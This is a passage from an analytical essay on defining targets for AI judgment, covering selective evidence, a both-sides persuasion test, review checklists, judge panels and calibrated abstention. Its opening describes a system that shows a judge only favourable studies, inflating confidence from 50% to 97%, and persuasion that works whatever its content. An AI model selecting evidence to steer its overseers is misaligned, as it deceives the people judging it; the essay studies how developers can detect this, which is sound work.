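More deliberation may not help if the system being judged chooses what the judge reads. Suppose a judge thinks a transit plan is as likely to be good as bad, and each study is twice as likely to favour the plan if the plan is good than if it is bad. One favourable study should raise the judge's confidence that the plan is good to 67%, and five should raise it to 97%. But if plenty of studies exist on both sides and the system shows only favourable ones, it could have found five for a bad plan too. A judge who spends hours reading all five without accounting for this selection will end up 97% confident when they should still be at 50%.

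One possible sign of illegitimate persuasion, which Carlsmith discusses, is that it would have worked whatever its content. A developer can test for this by having the system argue for opposite conclusions to separate groups of judges. If each group adopts the conclusion the system argued for, the verdicts are weak evidence about the question. Passing the test doesn't prove the system is honest, because some misleading arguments work only for one side.

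It is safer if some of the evidence comes from sources that the system did not select. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method further, similarly required philosophical theories to support a principle on grounds partly independent of the judgments it was meant to fit. Hindsight ratings of the shopping chatbots were independent in this way.

Even a system with no stake in the verdict can change it. Liu and colleagues tested a checklist of common criticisms, learned from past reviews, that a language model applies to each paper before the reviewers judge it. They defined the target as the average verdict of all eligible reviewers *without* the checklist. The error of a committee that uses it is then

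variance between committees + (average with checklist − average without)²

A checklist can reduce the first term by making reviewers consider the same issues, but it can increase the second by making them all neglect something else. In simulations with language models as reviewers, a checklist reduced the error of three-member committees by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. In a study with 20 people, the error in their ranking of papers fell from 0.48 to 0.22, measured against the conference's own order. The checklist appears to have helped overall, but only the comparison with unaided verdicts could show this, because reviewers could also have agreed more if the checklist had misled them all.

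### Choosing a specification

A developer can define the target in several ways, which require different data:

| Target | Training and test data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One named person's verdict | Many slow judgments by that person, some of them repeated | Expensive, and serves only that person |
| A panel's average verdict | Independent verdicts from judges drawn at random from a defined pool | Hides splits within the panel |
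| The distribution of verdicts | Several independent verdicts on at least some items | Leaves open how to act on a split |
| A calibrated prediction that can abstain | Any of the above, plus slow judgments on unfamiliar cases | May abstain on the cases that matter most |

A specific person's deliberation is the natural target when the answer depends on that person's needs, as with Alice's lectures. But Alice would need 500 hours to make a hundred five-hour judgments, and her interests might change before she finished.

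For public questions, such as whether a politician's claim is misleading, a panel's judgment makes more sense as the target and is also easier to predict. Given the variances Cortes and Lawrence estimated, even an ideal forecast would typically miss one unknown reviewer's score by 1.2 points, but the average of three reviewers' scores by only 0.7. The judges should record their verdicts before any discussion. The developer has to decide who belongs in the pool of judges, because the data can't determine that.

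One verdict per item can be enough for training, because the differences between randomly chosen judges average out over many items. The test set needs at least two verdicts for some items, to show how much error is unavoidable. For instance, if a model predicted the NeurIPS decisions with a squared error of 0.14, 0.115 of that would come from disagreement between committees and 0.025 from the model's mistakes.

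An average doesn't show how much judges disagree. If every judge rates a lecture 50 out of 100, its average is the same as if half rate it 20 and half rate it 80. A model that predicts the whole distribution would distinguish these cases, and a developer who used its predictions as a reward could see when a system was pleasing most people at the expense of a few. How much weight to give those few is again a value judgment.

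Calibration alone does not determine when a system should abstain. A model may give papers a 50% chance of acceptance because committees would split over them or because it can't distinguish good papers from bad ones, and its forecasts can be perfectly calibrated either way. A second, independent verdict on each paper separates the two cases. If committees are evenly split on each paper, the two verdicts will disagree half the time, but if the uncertainty comes only from the model, they may agree on every paper. The developer should collect a slow judgment when the model is the source of the uncertainty. When committees are split, another verdict would mostly record which committee gave it, so the system should report that careful people disagree.
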